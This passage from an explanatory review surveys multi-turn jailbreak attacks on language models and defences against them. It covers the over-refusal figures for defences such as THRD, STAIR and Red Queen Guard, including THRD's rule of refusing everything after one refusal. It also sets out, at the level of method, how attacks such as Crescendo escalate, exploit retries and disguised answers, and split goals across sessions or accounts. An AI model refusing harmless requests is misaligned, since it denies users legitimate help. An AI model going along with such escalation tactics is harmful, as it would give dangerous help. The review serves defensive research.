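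They also compared two patterns of activation, one that separated harmful conversations from harmless ones and one that separated successful attacks from failed ones. The two patterns had little in common. Apparently, a model's activations can indicate that a conversation is harmful without the model refusing. But the second pattern is only a rough measure of refusal, because attacks also fail in other ways.

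The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the model's reply with a probe trained on single exchanges, while Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message and got their clearest results from patterns derived from multi-turn attacks. The model's activations may well contain a signal of harm that a detector trained on single exchanges misses. Part of Husieva and Alvarez's result is also unsurprising, since the last messages of an attack tend to be the most explicit.

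A developer could therefore train a probe on whole conversations, but it might not work on new attacks. The patterns that Husieva and Alvarez derived from one attack worked less well on the others, especially when X-Teaming was involved.

### A detector that reads only the user's messages

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested another internal signal. GradSafe, a detector for single prompts, pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which describes how to change the model's weights to make that reply more likely. Unsafe prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe scores a new prompt by how closely its gradient matches a typical unsafe one. Sheta and colleagues scored the user's messages this way, either one at a time or in groups of consecutive messages, and used the highest result as the conversation's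 score.

They used the 537 human-written attacks that Li, Han and colleagues published in 2024. With groups of three messages, the detector had an AUC of 0.98 when the harmless examples were 183 tidy conversations written by an AI model. The AUC fell to 0.76 with 2,000 real conversations of similar length from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, as the harmless examples. A threshold that flagged 9% of the AI-written conversations flagged 91% of the real ones.

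Some of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak attempts, which the researchers deliberately left in and counted as harmless. The actual false-positive rate was therefore probably a little lower, but a provider still couldn't use a detector that flagged anything close to 91% of its customers.

The next table gives the AUC against the real conversations, including a test on 149 successful Crescendo attacks.

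| User messages scored together | Human-written attacks | Successful Crescendo attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector usually scored the attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. Crescendo's messages are neutral and formal, while ordinary conversations include emotional arguments, role-play and sensitive questions. Scoring more messages together made the detector worse, probably because the harmless messages diluted whatever signal the others contained. This pattern didn't hold on a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, where scoring all the messages together worked slightly better than the alternatives, though the detector did little better than guessing at any setting.

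The detector never received the model's replies, because Sheta and colleagues wanted to catch attacks before the model answered. In a Crescendo attack, most of the harmful material is in those replies. The guard model Llama Guard 3 did even worse under the same restriction, with an AUC between 0.14 and 0.19 on the successful Crescendo attacks, although its designers meant it to judge responses as well as prompts. These results are strong evidence against relying on the user's side of a conversation alone, but they don't show how well a detector would do with both sides.

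### The comparison with people

Psychologists often explain the foot-in-the-door effect by saying that people who agree to a small request start to see themselves as helpful, or want to appear consistent. Russinovich and colleagues didn't test whether anything similar happens in a model, but the pasted conversations are the closest thing to a test, and they are evidence against it. The attack generally worked even when the earlier replies were part of the user's message, so the model didn't need to have agreed to anything.

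One attack, named after the foot-in-the-door effect, works by small steps. Zhang and colleagues gave all attacks the same budget and required three judges to agree. Under those conditions, this attack succeeded on 7.6% of tasks against GPT-5 and 28.9% against Llama 3 70B, while Crescendo succeeded on 18.3% and 63.5%, respectively. This suggests that small steps alone are not enough, but it doesn't refute the analogy, because the attack could be badly designed.

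The analogy also fails when the model refuses. A person remembers having refused, but the software that automates Crescendo deletes a refused message from the conversation and tries another, up to ten times in a run, so the model's context contains only requests it has accepted. Each deletion is also followed by another attempt, which makes it hard to separate the effects of escalation and repeated attempts.

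### How much comes from trying again

If an attacker has a 20% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A weak method can therefore look very powerful if the attacker can repeat it.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 35% for single-turn attacks and 86% for attacks of up to five turns, and attributes the improvement to how the attack adapts to the model's replies. But if five independent tries each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time, so repetition alone could produce a gain of that size.

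Repeated attempts can also succeed without a conversation. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalization in a single prompt. With 1,000 tries per task, it succeeded on 89% or 93% of 159 HarmBench tasks against GPT-4.1 mini, depending on the judge.

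Calculations like the one that gives 89% assume that every task is equally hard, which can make them overestimate success. PAIR succeeded against GPT-4 in an average of 40% of runs. Under that assumption, it would have succeeded at least once on 99% of tasks, but the actual figure was 76%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain gaps of this kind. The formula for repeated tries holds for each task separately, so the average has to come afterwards:

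average success after *k* tries = average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*

where *p*ᵢ is the chance of success in one try at task *i*. When these chances differ, the result is always lower than the formula gives for the average chance, provided that there is more than one try. Extra tries do little for the easy tasks, which have usually succeeded already, and little for the nearly impossible ones.

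For example, PAIR's two figures would fit a set in which 24% of the tasks were impossible and the rest had a 53% chance of success per run. The table compares this with a set in which every task has a 40% chance.

| Runs | Every task at 40% | 24% impossible, the rest at 53% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 59% |
| 5 | 92% | 74% |
| 10 | 99% | 76% |

Ten runs can't show whether a task is really impossible or just very hard. Feng and colleagues tried to predict the results of 1,000 tries from the first 100. A simple method, which treated tasks with no successes so far as impossible, was wrong by 12 percentage points on average. Their own method allows for a range of small but real chances, and its average error was only 1.7 points. It uses the approximation

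share of tasks broken after *N* tries ≈ 1 − *C* × *N*^(−α)

where *C* and α come from the early results. If α is 0.5, an attacker needs a hundred times as many tries to cut the share of unbroken tasks to a tenth. If every task had the same 20% chance, about ten more tries would be enough. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the exact shape of the curve, but the slowdown comes from differences between tasks and doesn't depend on that detail.

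Feng and colleagues also found that the letter-changing attack did worse than one based on specially trained prompts when each had one try, but better by the fifteenth try. A test with a single try can therefore rank attacks in the wrong order for an attacker who keeps trying. Feng and colleagues studied only single-turn attacks, so their results don't show how quickly escalation improves with repetition.

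Comparing Crescendo with PAIR suggests that repetition is only part of the explanation. When each attack was run ten times per task, Crescendo succeeded on 11 more of the 50 tasks than PAIR. But both attacks make several attempts within each run, so the comparison doesn't hold the amount of repetition constant.

### Comparing the parts of an attack

Zhang and colleagues came closer to holding the attack budget constant. When they limited attacks to ten exchanges without restarts, still using each attack's own judge, Crescendo's success rate changed by at most 5 points on any of four models, while ActorBreaker's fell by 20 to 36 points. Much of ActorBreaker's success evidently came from restarts, whereas Crescendo gained little from the extra budget. The smaller budget still allowed three retries per message, so this doesn't show how Crescendo would do without retries.

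The researchers then replaced the component that writes Crescendo's messages with the equivalent from other attacks, and Crescendo succeeded substantially less often. Swapping the component that rewords a message after a failure, or the one that decides whether to continue, retry or start over, had a smaller effect. The two best message-writing components, from Crescendo and X-Teaming, both respond to the model's latest reply, which supports the view that using the context well matters more than persistence.

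Swapping the components in a different order might have changed how much credit each one received. Handling setbacks well clearly helps, since the hybrid attack CrescendoX beat both of its source attacks on 19 of 21 models. In another test, the researchers repeated Crescendo's single strategy with some randomness in the wording. After enough runs, it did about as well as X-Teaming's list of different strategies, so repeating a good strategy can apparently replace planning many different ones.

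The benchmark compares multi-turn attacks only with one another, so it can't measure how much more a conversation achieves than the same number of single-turn attempts. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, address this more directly by comparing attacks matched for context length or number of queries. They found that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised the harmful goal across turns than on either quantity.

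The evidence suggests that Crescendo works mainly because of context, with retries adding to its success. Retries account for much more of the reported success of attacks that restart many times.

### What this means for defence

A provider can make retries less useful by limiting their number. An attacker with a 20% chance per try succeeds 49% of the time in three tries, compared with 89% in ten. Making the model more resistant also helps, but an attacker with enough tries will still probably succeed. At 2% per try, ten tries succeed 18% of the time and a hundred tries succeed 87% of the time. To enforce a limit, the provider has to count refused requests even after the user deletes them from the conversation, because the model no longer receives them.

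Limits on retries do little against an attack that works the first time. In the profanity test, the three-step conversation had a 99.9% chance of acceptance without retries. Developers can include such conversations in a model's refusal training, so that its refusals depend on where a conversation has led as well as how the latest message is worded. But the protection may not carry over to other attacks. Rahman and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 that had extra training on ActorBreaker's conversations. It was much more resistant to ActorBreaker but no more resistant to X-Teaming.

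A separate check on the reply is useful because it can be run without the earlier turns influencing it. In the tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the probe usually classified more of a harmful reply as harmful when less of the conversation came before it. But some replies are harmful only because of what came before. For example, if a customer asks a bookshop's chatbot who committed the murder in a novel, a filter that receives only the answer "the gardener" can't detect that it gives away the ending.

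## Judging the whole conversation

A filter that received the customer's question along with the answer "the gardener" could recognise a spoiler. The simplest conversation-level defence likewise gives a guard model the full history with the newest message, and the guard model labels the conversation "safe" or "unsafe".

Giving a safeguard model the conversation history doesn't always help it catch attacks. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (*Conf-Guard*, 2026) ran a small version of Llama Guard 3 with and without the history, setting its threshold each time to wrongly stop 5% of harmless conversations. With the history, it missed more attacks on five of six test sets. On one set, the share of attack conversations in which the user received a harmful response rose from 22.6% without the history to 60.6% with it.

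Dilution may be part of the reason. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) hid harmful passages in neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length. The table shows the share of harmful passages that guard models flagged, as an average over 13 models and for two of them individually.

| Length in words | Average of 13 models | Llama Guard 3 8B | GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76% | 66% | 84% |
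| 1,024 | 64% | 38% | 82% |
| 4,096 | 45% | 26% | 81% |
| 16,384 | 33% | 16% | 79% |
| 32,768 | 25% | 15% | 69% |

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard held up best, but it flagged about a fifth of the harmless texts at every length. Llama Guard 3 flagged 8% of them at the shortest length and 2% at the longest.

When Chen and colleagues filled the space with copies of the harmful passage instead of Wikipedia text, average recall fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from the shrinking share of harmful text rather than from length. They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of a text influences a model's output. In six guard models, attention on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as the Wikipedia text grew.

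The decline begins at ordinary conversation lengths. X-Teaming's successful conversations, for example, were very roughly 1,200 to 4,000 words long. But the measured decline may not predict how many escalation attacks a guard model would miss, because an escalation attack keeps much the same subject while its requests become more explicit, rather than surrounding one harmful passage with unrelated text.

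Chen and colleagues had six guard models check long texts in pieces, which improved their average results by 22%. But splitting a conversation this way can separate the turns that reveal an escalation only when read together.

### Summarising each message first

Longer inputs also take more computing power. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. Joining 24 messages of 256 tokens each gives 6,144 tokens and about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer of the network. Processing the messages separately takes about 1.6 million per layer in total.

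*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-level detector based on this saving. First, a small language model converts each message into a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network then compares the summaries, using their order and whether the user or the model wrote each message. It can also use individual words from any message. The detector outputs a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak and flags anything above 50%.

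The researchers tested it on 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, given the last four messages | 36.2% | 88.5% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 5.8% |
| Simple average of the message summaries | 75.6% | 92.1% | 4.6% |
| Two-level detector | 92.1% | 95.9% | 2.8% |

Replacing the second level with a simple average, while keeping the same kind of first level, lowered recall by 16.5 points. Much of the evidence is evidently in how the messages relate to one another.

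The comparison favours Hu and colleagues' detector over Claude because only the detector was trained on conversations like those in the test. Many of the test conversations came from the same public collections as its 98,626 training conversations or followed the same attack patterns, although Hu and colleagues removed duplicates.

The precision of 95.9% also depends on a test set in which 42% of the conversations were attacks. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 3%, or roughly 30 false alarms for each attack detected. Ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms than the test did, because the researchers had added harmless conversations that resembled attacks to the test set.

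The detector keeps only the latest 24 messages and at most 256 tokens of each, so it can miss evidence outside those limits. Hu and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to the detector to future work.

### Scoring risk without retraining

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, avoided training altogether by giving written instructions to an existing language model. The model rates the newest message from 1 to 5 for risk. It also checks the conversation for signs of escalation and, in riskier cases, checks whether its own last reply could help someone cause harm. The system then calculates

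score = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × *H*

where *R* is the rating of the newest message and *H* is a penalty based on the two checks from the previous turn. *H* is zero if neither check found a problem. The penalty counts for less as *R* rises, because a message with the top rating is enough for a refusal by itself. The model answers normally if the score is 2 or less, answers cautiously if it is between 2 and 3.5, and refuses if it is higher.

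Suppose, for illustration, that a suspicious history gives an *H* of 2. A message rated 3 then scores 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and the model refuses. After a clean history, the same message scores 3 and gets a cautious answer.

Ma and colleagues describe this as accumulating risk, but the score is not a running total. The system adds a small penalty if scores rise or stay level over three turns. Otherwise, earlier turns affect the score mainly through the escalation check, which rereads the whole conversation at every turn. That check is also the main reason the defence delays each turn by about 15 to 22 seconds on a single graphics card.

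On HarmBench tasks, THRD cut X-Teaming's success rate from 86.7% to 1.6% on Llama 3 8B and from 100% to 4.0% on Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. THRD raised the refusal rate on these prompts from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama and from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen. SAGE, a defence for single messages that the researchers applied at every turn, cut X-Teaming's success rate on Llama to 17.5% but refused 99.6% of the harmless prompts.

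After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in the conversation. This rule lowers X-Teaming's success rate on Llama from 5.2% to 1.6%. XSTest contains only single prompts, so it can't measure how the rule affects honest users, who are more likely to trigger a false alarm the longer they talk. Ma and colleagues accept that the rule may be too strict for general use.

### What Conf-Guard guarantees

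A provider that scores conversations has to choose a threshold, and Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem propose a way to set it with a statistical guarantee. Their system, Conf-Guard, scores the conversation after each new response but before the user receives it, and ends the conversation if the score falls below the threshold. It works with any scoring method. The researchers combined a guard model's output with a measure of how unusual the latest response was compared with harmless ones.

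To set the threshold, the provider needs a sample of attack conversations with the first harmful response labeled in each. Suppose it has 60 conversations and wants to stop 90% of attacks in time. It chooses the least strict threshold that stops at least 55 of the 60 before the user receives anything harmful.

Suppose a new attack arrives, and the provider ranks all 61 attacks by how strict the threshold would have to be to stop each one. If the new attack comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that the threshold stops it is therefore at least 55 in 61, or 90.2%. Statisticians call this a conformal guarantee. It doesn't require the scores to be accurate or to follow any particular distribution.

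The guarantee covers only attacks, so a system that immediately ended every conversation would satisfy it. With a less accurate score, the provider has to set a stricter threshold to stop the same share of attacks, which ends more honest users' conversations. The guarantee also applies to one conversation at a time, so an attacker who keeps starting new ones may eventually get through.

The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the old and new attacks carries no information. It would hold if the provider picked red teams at random from a fixed pool, used some to set the threshold and faced the others afterward. Real attackers learn which methods fail and switch to ones that work. Their conversations then tend to fall at the difficult end of the ranking, and the 90.2% no longer applies.

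When the researchers set the threshold using some attack strategies and tested it on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all. Statistical corrections exist for some shifts in the data, but the researchers left these for future work. A provider can also collect new attacks and reset the threshold, though the threshold will always be based on attacks the provider already has.

The next table gives the share of attack conversations in which the user received a harmful response, with every system set to stop 5% of harmless conversations. The human-written attacks come from the red teamers that Li, Han and colleagues hired in 2024.

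| System | Attacks written by Gemini | Attacks written by GPT-4.1 | Attacks written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 9.6% | 18.8% | 47.7% |
| WildGuard | 23.6% | 5.8% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 35.1% | 11.1% | 31.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, no history | 22.6% | 22.1% | 40.7% |
| Conf-Guard | 10.1% | 3.8% | 19.8% |

Conf-Guard did best on two of the three sets and was close to the best on the third. But it missed about five times as many of the human-written attacks as of those written by GPT-4.1. The harmless examples in the human-written set were also real conversations, taken from WildChat, which had triggered many false alarms in the gradient-based detector that Sheta, Deuja and colleagues tested. Testing detectors only on AI-written conversations probably makes them look better than they are.

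### Judging a response together with its prompt

People have tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers much more. These guard models are trained on AI-written examples that follow a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and block. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) checked prompts with one classifier and responses with another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that that version refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

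Its response classifier didn't receive the prompt, so it could miss a harmful answer whose meaning depended on the question. Attackers exploited this by having the model answer in terms that sounded harmless out of context. Such disguises can also make the model less capable. In a test of two attacks that combined disguised answers with scattered requests, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with the other.

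The successor uses an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the response, along with the conversation so far, as the model generates it. Running this classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so later versions run a lighter check first. In the final version, that check is a probe that reads the activations of the model writing the answer, which takes almost no compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines their scores.

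Cunningham and colleagues had red teamers look for a method that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if its answers to more than five of the questions had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Language models graded the answers against a list of topics that a full answer should cover.

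| System | Relative computing cost | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The first row shows a newer build of the old design, which refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% did not come from judging prompts and responses together. But adding the prompt roughly halved both the refusal rate and the number of vulnerabilities per attempt.

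The evidence on vulnerabilities is weaker than the number of attempts suggests, because the red teamers found so few. At the old system's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions changed between some of the tests.

The 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's system, or one request in 2,000, is far lower than the 2.8% false-positive rate of Hu and colleagues' two-level detector. The figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts requests and Hu and colleagues count conversations. Anthropic's system also covers only a few subjects that rarely come up, whereas the two-level detector covers all kinds of jailbreaks.

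### Training the model on conversations

A developer can also fine-tune the model on attack conversations that end in safe answers, instead of adding a filter. XGuard-Train, which Rahman and colleagues released with X-Teaming, contains 30,000 such conversations based on 10,000 harmful requests. They report that models trained on part of it resisted multi-turn attacks 28.3% better than models trained on an earlier, much smaller collection.

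Another way is to train on preference pairs. Each pair contains a conversation, a harmful reply and a safe reply, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches the model to favour the safe one. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ(β × [log(*p*_safe / *q*_safe) − log(*p*_harm / *q*_harm)])

where *p* is the probability that the model now gives to a reply, *q* is the probability that it gave before training, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a given change counts. With β at 1, the loss starts at 0.69. If the safe reply becomes twice as likely and the harmful one half as likely, it falls to 0.22.

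In *Red Queen* (2024), Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues made 11,200 pairs from an attack in which the user pretends to be preventing someone else's crime. Training on these pairs, a method they call Red Queen Guard, cut the attack's success rate over all attempts from 37.9% to 1.3% on Llama 3.1 70B and from 50.2% to 0.1% on the 405B version. The test used new conversations but the same attack. The main results show little change in scores on reasoning and instruction-following tests, but they include no test of over-refusal.

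In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added pairs from the middle of conversations. Their attack software explored many possible continuations and used them to estimate how often each turn led to a successful attack. If a turn was risky enough, they paired the model's reply with a safer one, even if the original was harmless. In the bookshop example, this training might apply when the customer asks about the last scene, before the chatbot has revealed anything.

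This method, MUSE-D, made only a small difference beyond ordinary DPO on the model that had supplied the training conversations. The table shows success rates on HarmBench tasks.

| Model and attack | No extra training | DPO | MUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, the researchers' own attack | 36.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, actor-based attack | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers' own attack | 78.5% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
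| Qwen2.5 7B, actor-based attack | 57.0% | 38.5% | 14.5% |

The additional pairs helped Qwen a great deal against one attack and less against the other. Nearly half of the tasks remained vulnerable to the researchers' own attack.

Training on the middle of a conversation could easily cause over-refusal, because honest users may make the same requests. Yan and colleagues report mostly stable scores in mathematics and general knowledge, but few such questions would trigger a refusal. Their main results don't include a test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

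### Robustness and over-refusal side by side

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) made some of the missing comparisons in *TRACE*. They ran seven multi-turn attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with different defences and measured how often each version fully answered harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Each attack covered the same 120 harmful tasks, and the attack figures are shares of those tasks.

| Defence | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Average of seven attacks | Harmless prompts answered |
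|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 90.8% | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted to conversations | 49.1% | 89.2% | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| Training on XGuard-Train | 28.3% | 58.3% | 44.4% | 87.5% |
| Red Queen Guard | 20.8% | 30.8% | 37.5% | 78.8% |
| STAIR | 10.0% | 44.2% | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.2% | 20.8% | 14.5% | 93.3% |

Red Queen Guard had almost eliminated the attack it was made for, but it still allowed an average attack success rate of 37.5%, and the defended model's answer rate on harmless prompts was 14 percentage points lower than the undefended model's. X-Teaming still succeeded on 58.3% of tasks against a model trained on XGuard-Train, even though the conversations in that dataset came from X-Teaming itself.

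STAIR and TRACE both train the model to reason about safety before it answers. TRACE makes it list signs of manipulation, consider an innocent and a hostile explanation of the user's messages, and score each one. The model then answers, answers cautiously or declines. The training data included 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects, which probably helps explain why TRACE caused no over-refusal on these prompts. The reasoning added about 250 tokens per turn on harmless conversations.

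TRACE had an advantage in this comparison because Miah and colleagues trained it on conversations from five of the seven attacks. The other two attacks succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time against TRACE, close to the 24.2% and 20.0% against STAIR. But STAIR answered only about half of the harmless prompts, so TRACE's clearest advantage on unfamiliar attacks is that it refuses far fewer harmless requests. The harmless prompts were single messages, as in the test of THRD, so the results don't show how often either defence would interrupt a long, legitimate discussion of a sensitive subject.

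### Attackers who adapt

The tests differ in how much the attacker could react to the defence. Hu and colleagues used finished conversations, as did Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, and none of the attackers in them had tried to get past the detector under test. A recall of 92.1% on such conversations is weak evidence of how well a detector would catch an attacker who notices which conversations the provider stops and changes approach.

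The tests of THRD and TRACE were more realistic because the attack software responded to the defended model's replies, but it followed strategies designed without knowledge of either defence. THRD caught nearly all of X-Teaming's conversations within three turns, but Ma and colleagues expect attacks that escalate more slowly to be harder to catch. Both research teams acknowledge that an attacker who knew how their defence worked might get around it.

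Persistence helps attackers even without such knowledge. When Llama 3.1 8B was defended by TRACE, repeated single-turn attacks succeeded on 11.7% of tasks within three attempts and 38.3% within ten. The undefended model's rates were 67.5% and 90.8%, so TRACE made attacks much harder but didn't prevent them.

Anthropic's tests come closest to simulating attackers who adapt, because people spent long periods trying to beat each system. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no method that got it to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. The paid testers had also found no such method for the two-stage version, but experts outside that programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version's results are therefore encouraging for a narrow set of subjects, but they don't show that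 determined experts would fail.

### Goals spread over separate sessions

A better classifier could solve some of these problems, but every defence here starts over with each new conversation. THRD's permanent refusal lasts only until the conversation ends, and Conf-Guard does not carry its score over from earlier sessions.

Conversation-level defences can help against decomposition if all the subtasks appear in one conversation. The training data for the two-level detector included 2,095 attacks of this kind. If the user puts each subtask in its own session, though, even a perfect conversation classifier may correctly label every session safe. To connect the sessions, the provider would need a record that covers all of them.

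## Tracking a user across separate conversations

The simplest way to track a user across conversations is to keep a history of everything one account has asked. A user-level, or stateful, defence searches that history for a pattern that no single conversation reveals. Similarly, hotel staff who keep notes on callers might notice that the same person asked on Monday when the function room was busy, on Tuesday about parking and on Thursday when the bar closed.

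The idea predates chatbots. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) developed it for image classifiers, which label what a picture shows. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture of a dog by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. If the classifier runs on a company's servers, the attacker may have to find the right alteration by submitting a long series of nearly identical pictures. No single picture looks suspicious, but ordinary customers rarely send so many similar ones.

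The detector stored a compressed version of each account's recent pictures and measured how similar each new picture was to its nearest matches. If they were too similar, the company would close the account and the attacker would have to open another. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore measured the defence's strength by how many accounts an attack used up, assuming that each account required something like a phone number or a credit card.

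*Blacklight* (2020) challenged that assumption, arguing that a persistent attacker with several accounts could get past the detector. It used one shared history for all users instead. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) then tested both defences and two others against attackers who adapted. Attacks that had almost never worked against the strongest defence succeeded nearly every time against all four once adapted, partly because attackers could learn something about how the defence worked from every rejection or ban.

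The parts of a decomposed task may have little in common on the surface, which makes them harder for a language model's defences to connect. The defender has to recognise a shared purpose as well as similar wording.

### Keeping the most suspicious prompts

Brown and colleagues designed a user-level defence for decomposition attacks. A user may have sent hundreds of prompts in many sessions, too many for a model to reread each time, so the defence keeps only some of them:

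1. A guard model, which the researchers had trained on decomposed questions, scores each prompt for harmfulness.
2. The system keeps up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring prompts from all sessions, in a store called a buffer.
3. A second model reads the buffer, starting with the most suspicious prompt, and labels the user harmless or harmful.
4. If the label is "harmful", the provider refuses the user's later requests.

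A provider could instead have the model read the user's most recent prompts, but a week of emails and recipes would then push out a worrying question from the week before. In the buffer, a recipe gets a low score and displaces nothing important. The buffer also changes less often than a list of recent prompts, so the provider can reuse more of its earlier computation.

The researchers tested the defence on simulated users with between 10 and 400 past prompts. The table gives the AUC for two judging models.

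| Judging model | Without the buffer | With the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained much more, which Brown and colleagues attribute to its being better at learning from the text in its context window. Even so, an AUC of 0.86 means it would rank a harmless user as more suspicious than a malicious one in 14% of pairs.

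At a recall of 90%, only 13% to 19% of the defence's flags were correct. The paper's table mislabels the share of wrong flags as a false-positive rate. Precision falls when harmful queries are a small part of a user's traffic, although the buffer still performs far better than judging prompts separately.

The buffer holds only the prompts that the first step picks out. Brown and colleagues assume that an attacker's subquestions will, on average, score higher than the user's other prompts. This is reasonable if the other prompts ask for recipes, but less so if the user is a biologist whose everyday questions also sound alarming. The test was hard because the simulated users' harmless prompts were also about hazardous biology, but it did not use any real person's history.

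### Recording what a user has obtained

*Magnet* describes a defence that records the answers a user has received. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. A language model then reads the assistant's responses in every session and marks any listed components they contain. The system keeps these marks across sessions and flags the user once the marked components make up a chosen share of any list.

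For the surprise party, the list might be the date, the street and the dress code. A guest who had learned two of these would have two ticks out of three, whatever reasons they gave for asking. Users can disguise their purpose more easily than what they received. Repeated requests for the same detail and unrelated sessions add no ticks.

The researchers compared this record with two other detectors on 336 cases, using the same language model for all three.

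| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Judges a user's 20 most suspicious messages together | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Keeps a record of components | about 95% | 75.0% |

Most of the improvement came from considering the sessions together. The record's three-point lead in recall over the second detector, which resembles the buffer, could easily be due to chance.

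Experts have to anticipate an attack before this system can detect it, and the test covered only two kinds of harm. The ticks also never expire, so the system will tend to become more likely to flag customers the longer they stay, because they have had more time to collect the components of an attack by coincidence. Deleting old ticks would reduce this problem, but it would also make slow attacks harder to detect.

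### How evidence adds up

Both defences combine many weak pieces of evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how many they may need:

odds after *n* queries = odds before × *L*^*n*

Here *L* is how many times more likely a malicious user is than an honest one to send each query. The formula assumes the queries are independent evidence.

Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and a malicious user is 1.5 times as likely as an honest one to send each relevant query. The odds that a given user is malicious start at 1 to 9,999. Eight relevant queries multiply those odds by 1.5^8, or about 25.6, which raises the probability from 0.01% to 0.26%. A provider that banned everyone who sent eight such queries would ban about 390 honest users for each malicious one. The probability passes 50% only after 23 queries, and even then a ban would be wrong nearly half the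 time.

The attack may be over by then. In tests by Brown and colleagues, a decomposition attack could call the strong model at most twelve times per question. Twelve queries of this kind would bring the probability to only 1.3%.

Better evidence from each query makes a large difference, as the next table shows.

| How much likelier each query is from a malicious user | Probability after eight queries | Queries needed to pass 50% |
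|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.26% | 23 |
| 2 times | 2.5% | 14 |
| 3 times | 40% | 9 |
| 5 times | 97.5% | 6 |

Some combinations of questions are rare among honest people even though each question is common. This is a good reason to give the whole buffer to a model, which can take the combination into account, instead of adding up the scores as if the questions were independent.

The evidence can also be weaker when queries depend on each other. Ten questions from a student working on one essay are closer to one piece of evidence than ten, so 23 queries may not be enough with real users.

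The same arithmetic shows the value of linking accounts. If one account sends 24 of these queries, the probability that its owner is malicious is about 63%. If the same person sends eight from each of three accounts that the provider can't link, the probability for each account is only 0.26%.

### One person with several accounts

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their defence depends on users keeping a stable identity. They note that opening new accounts takes effort and sometimes money, and that switching between accounts may look unusual. *Magnet* suggests investigating identifiers that are harder to multiply than user names, such as payment methods, device characteristics and internet addresses. These can also link the wrong people. A whole university may share a few internet addresses, so a provider that relied on them could mistake hundreds of students for one suspicious user.

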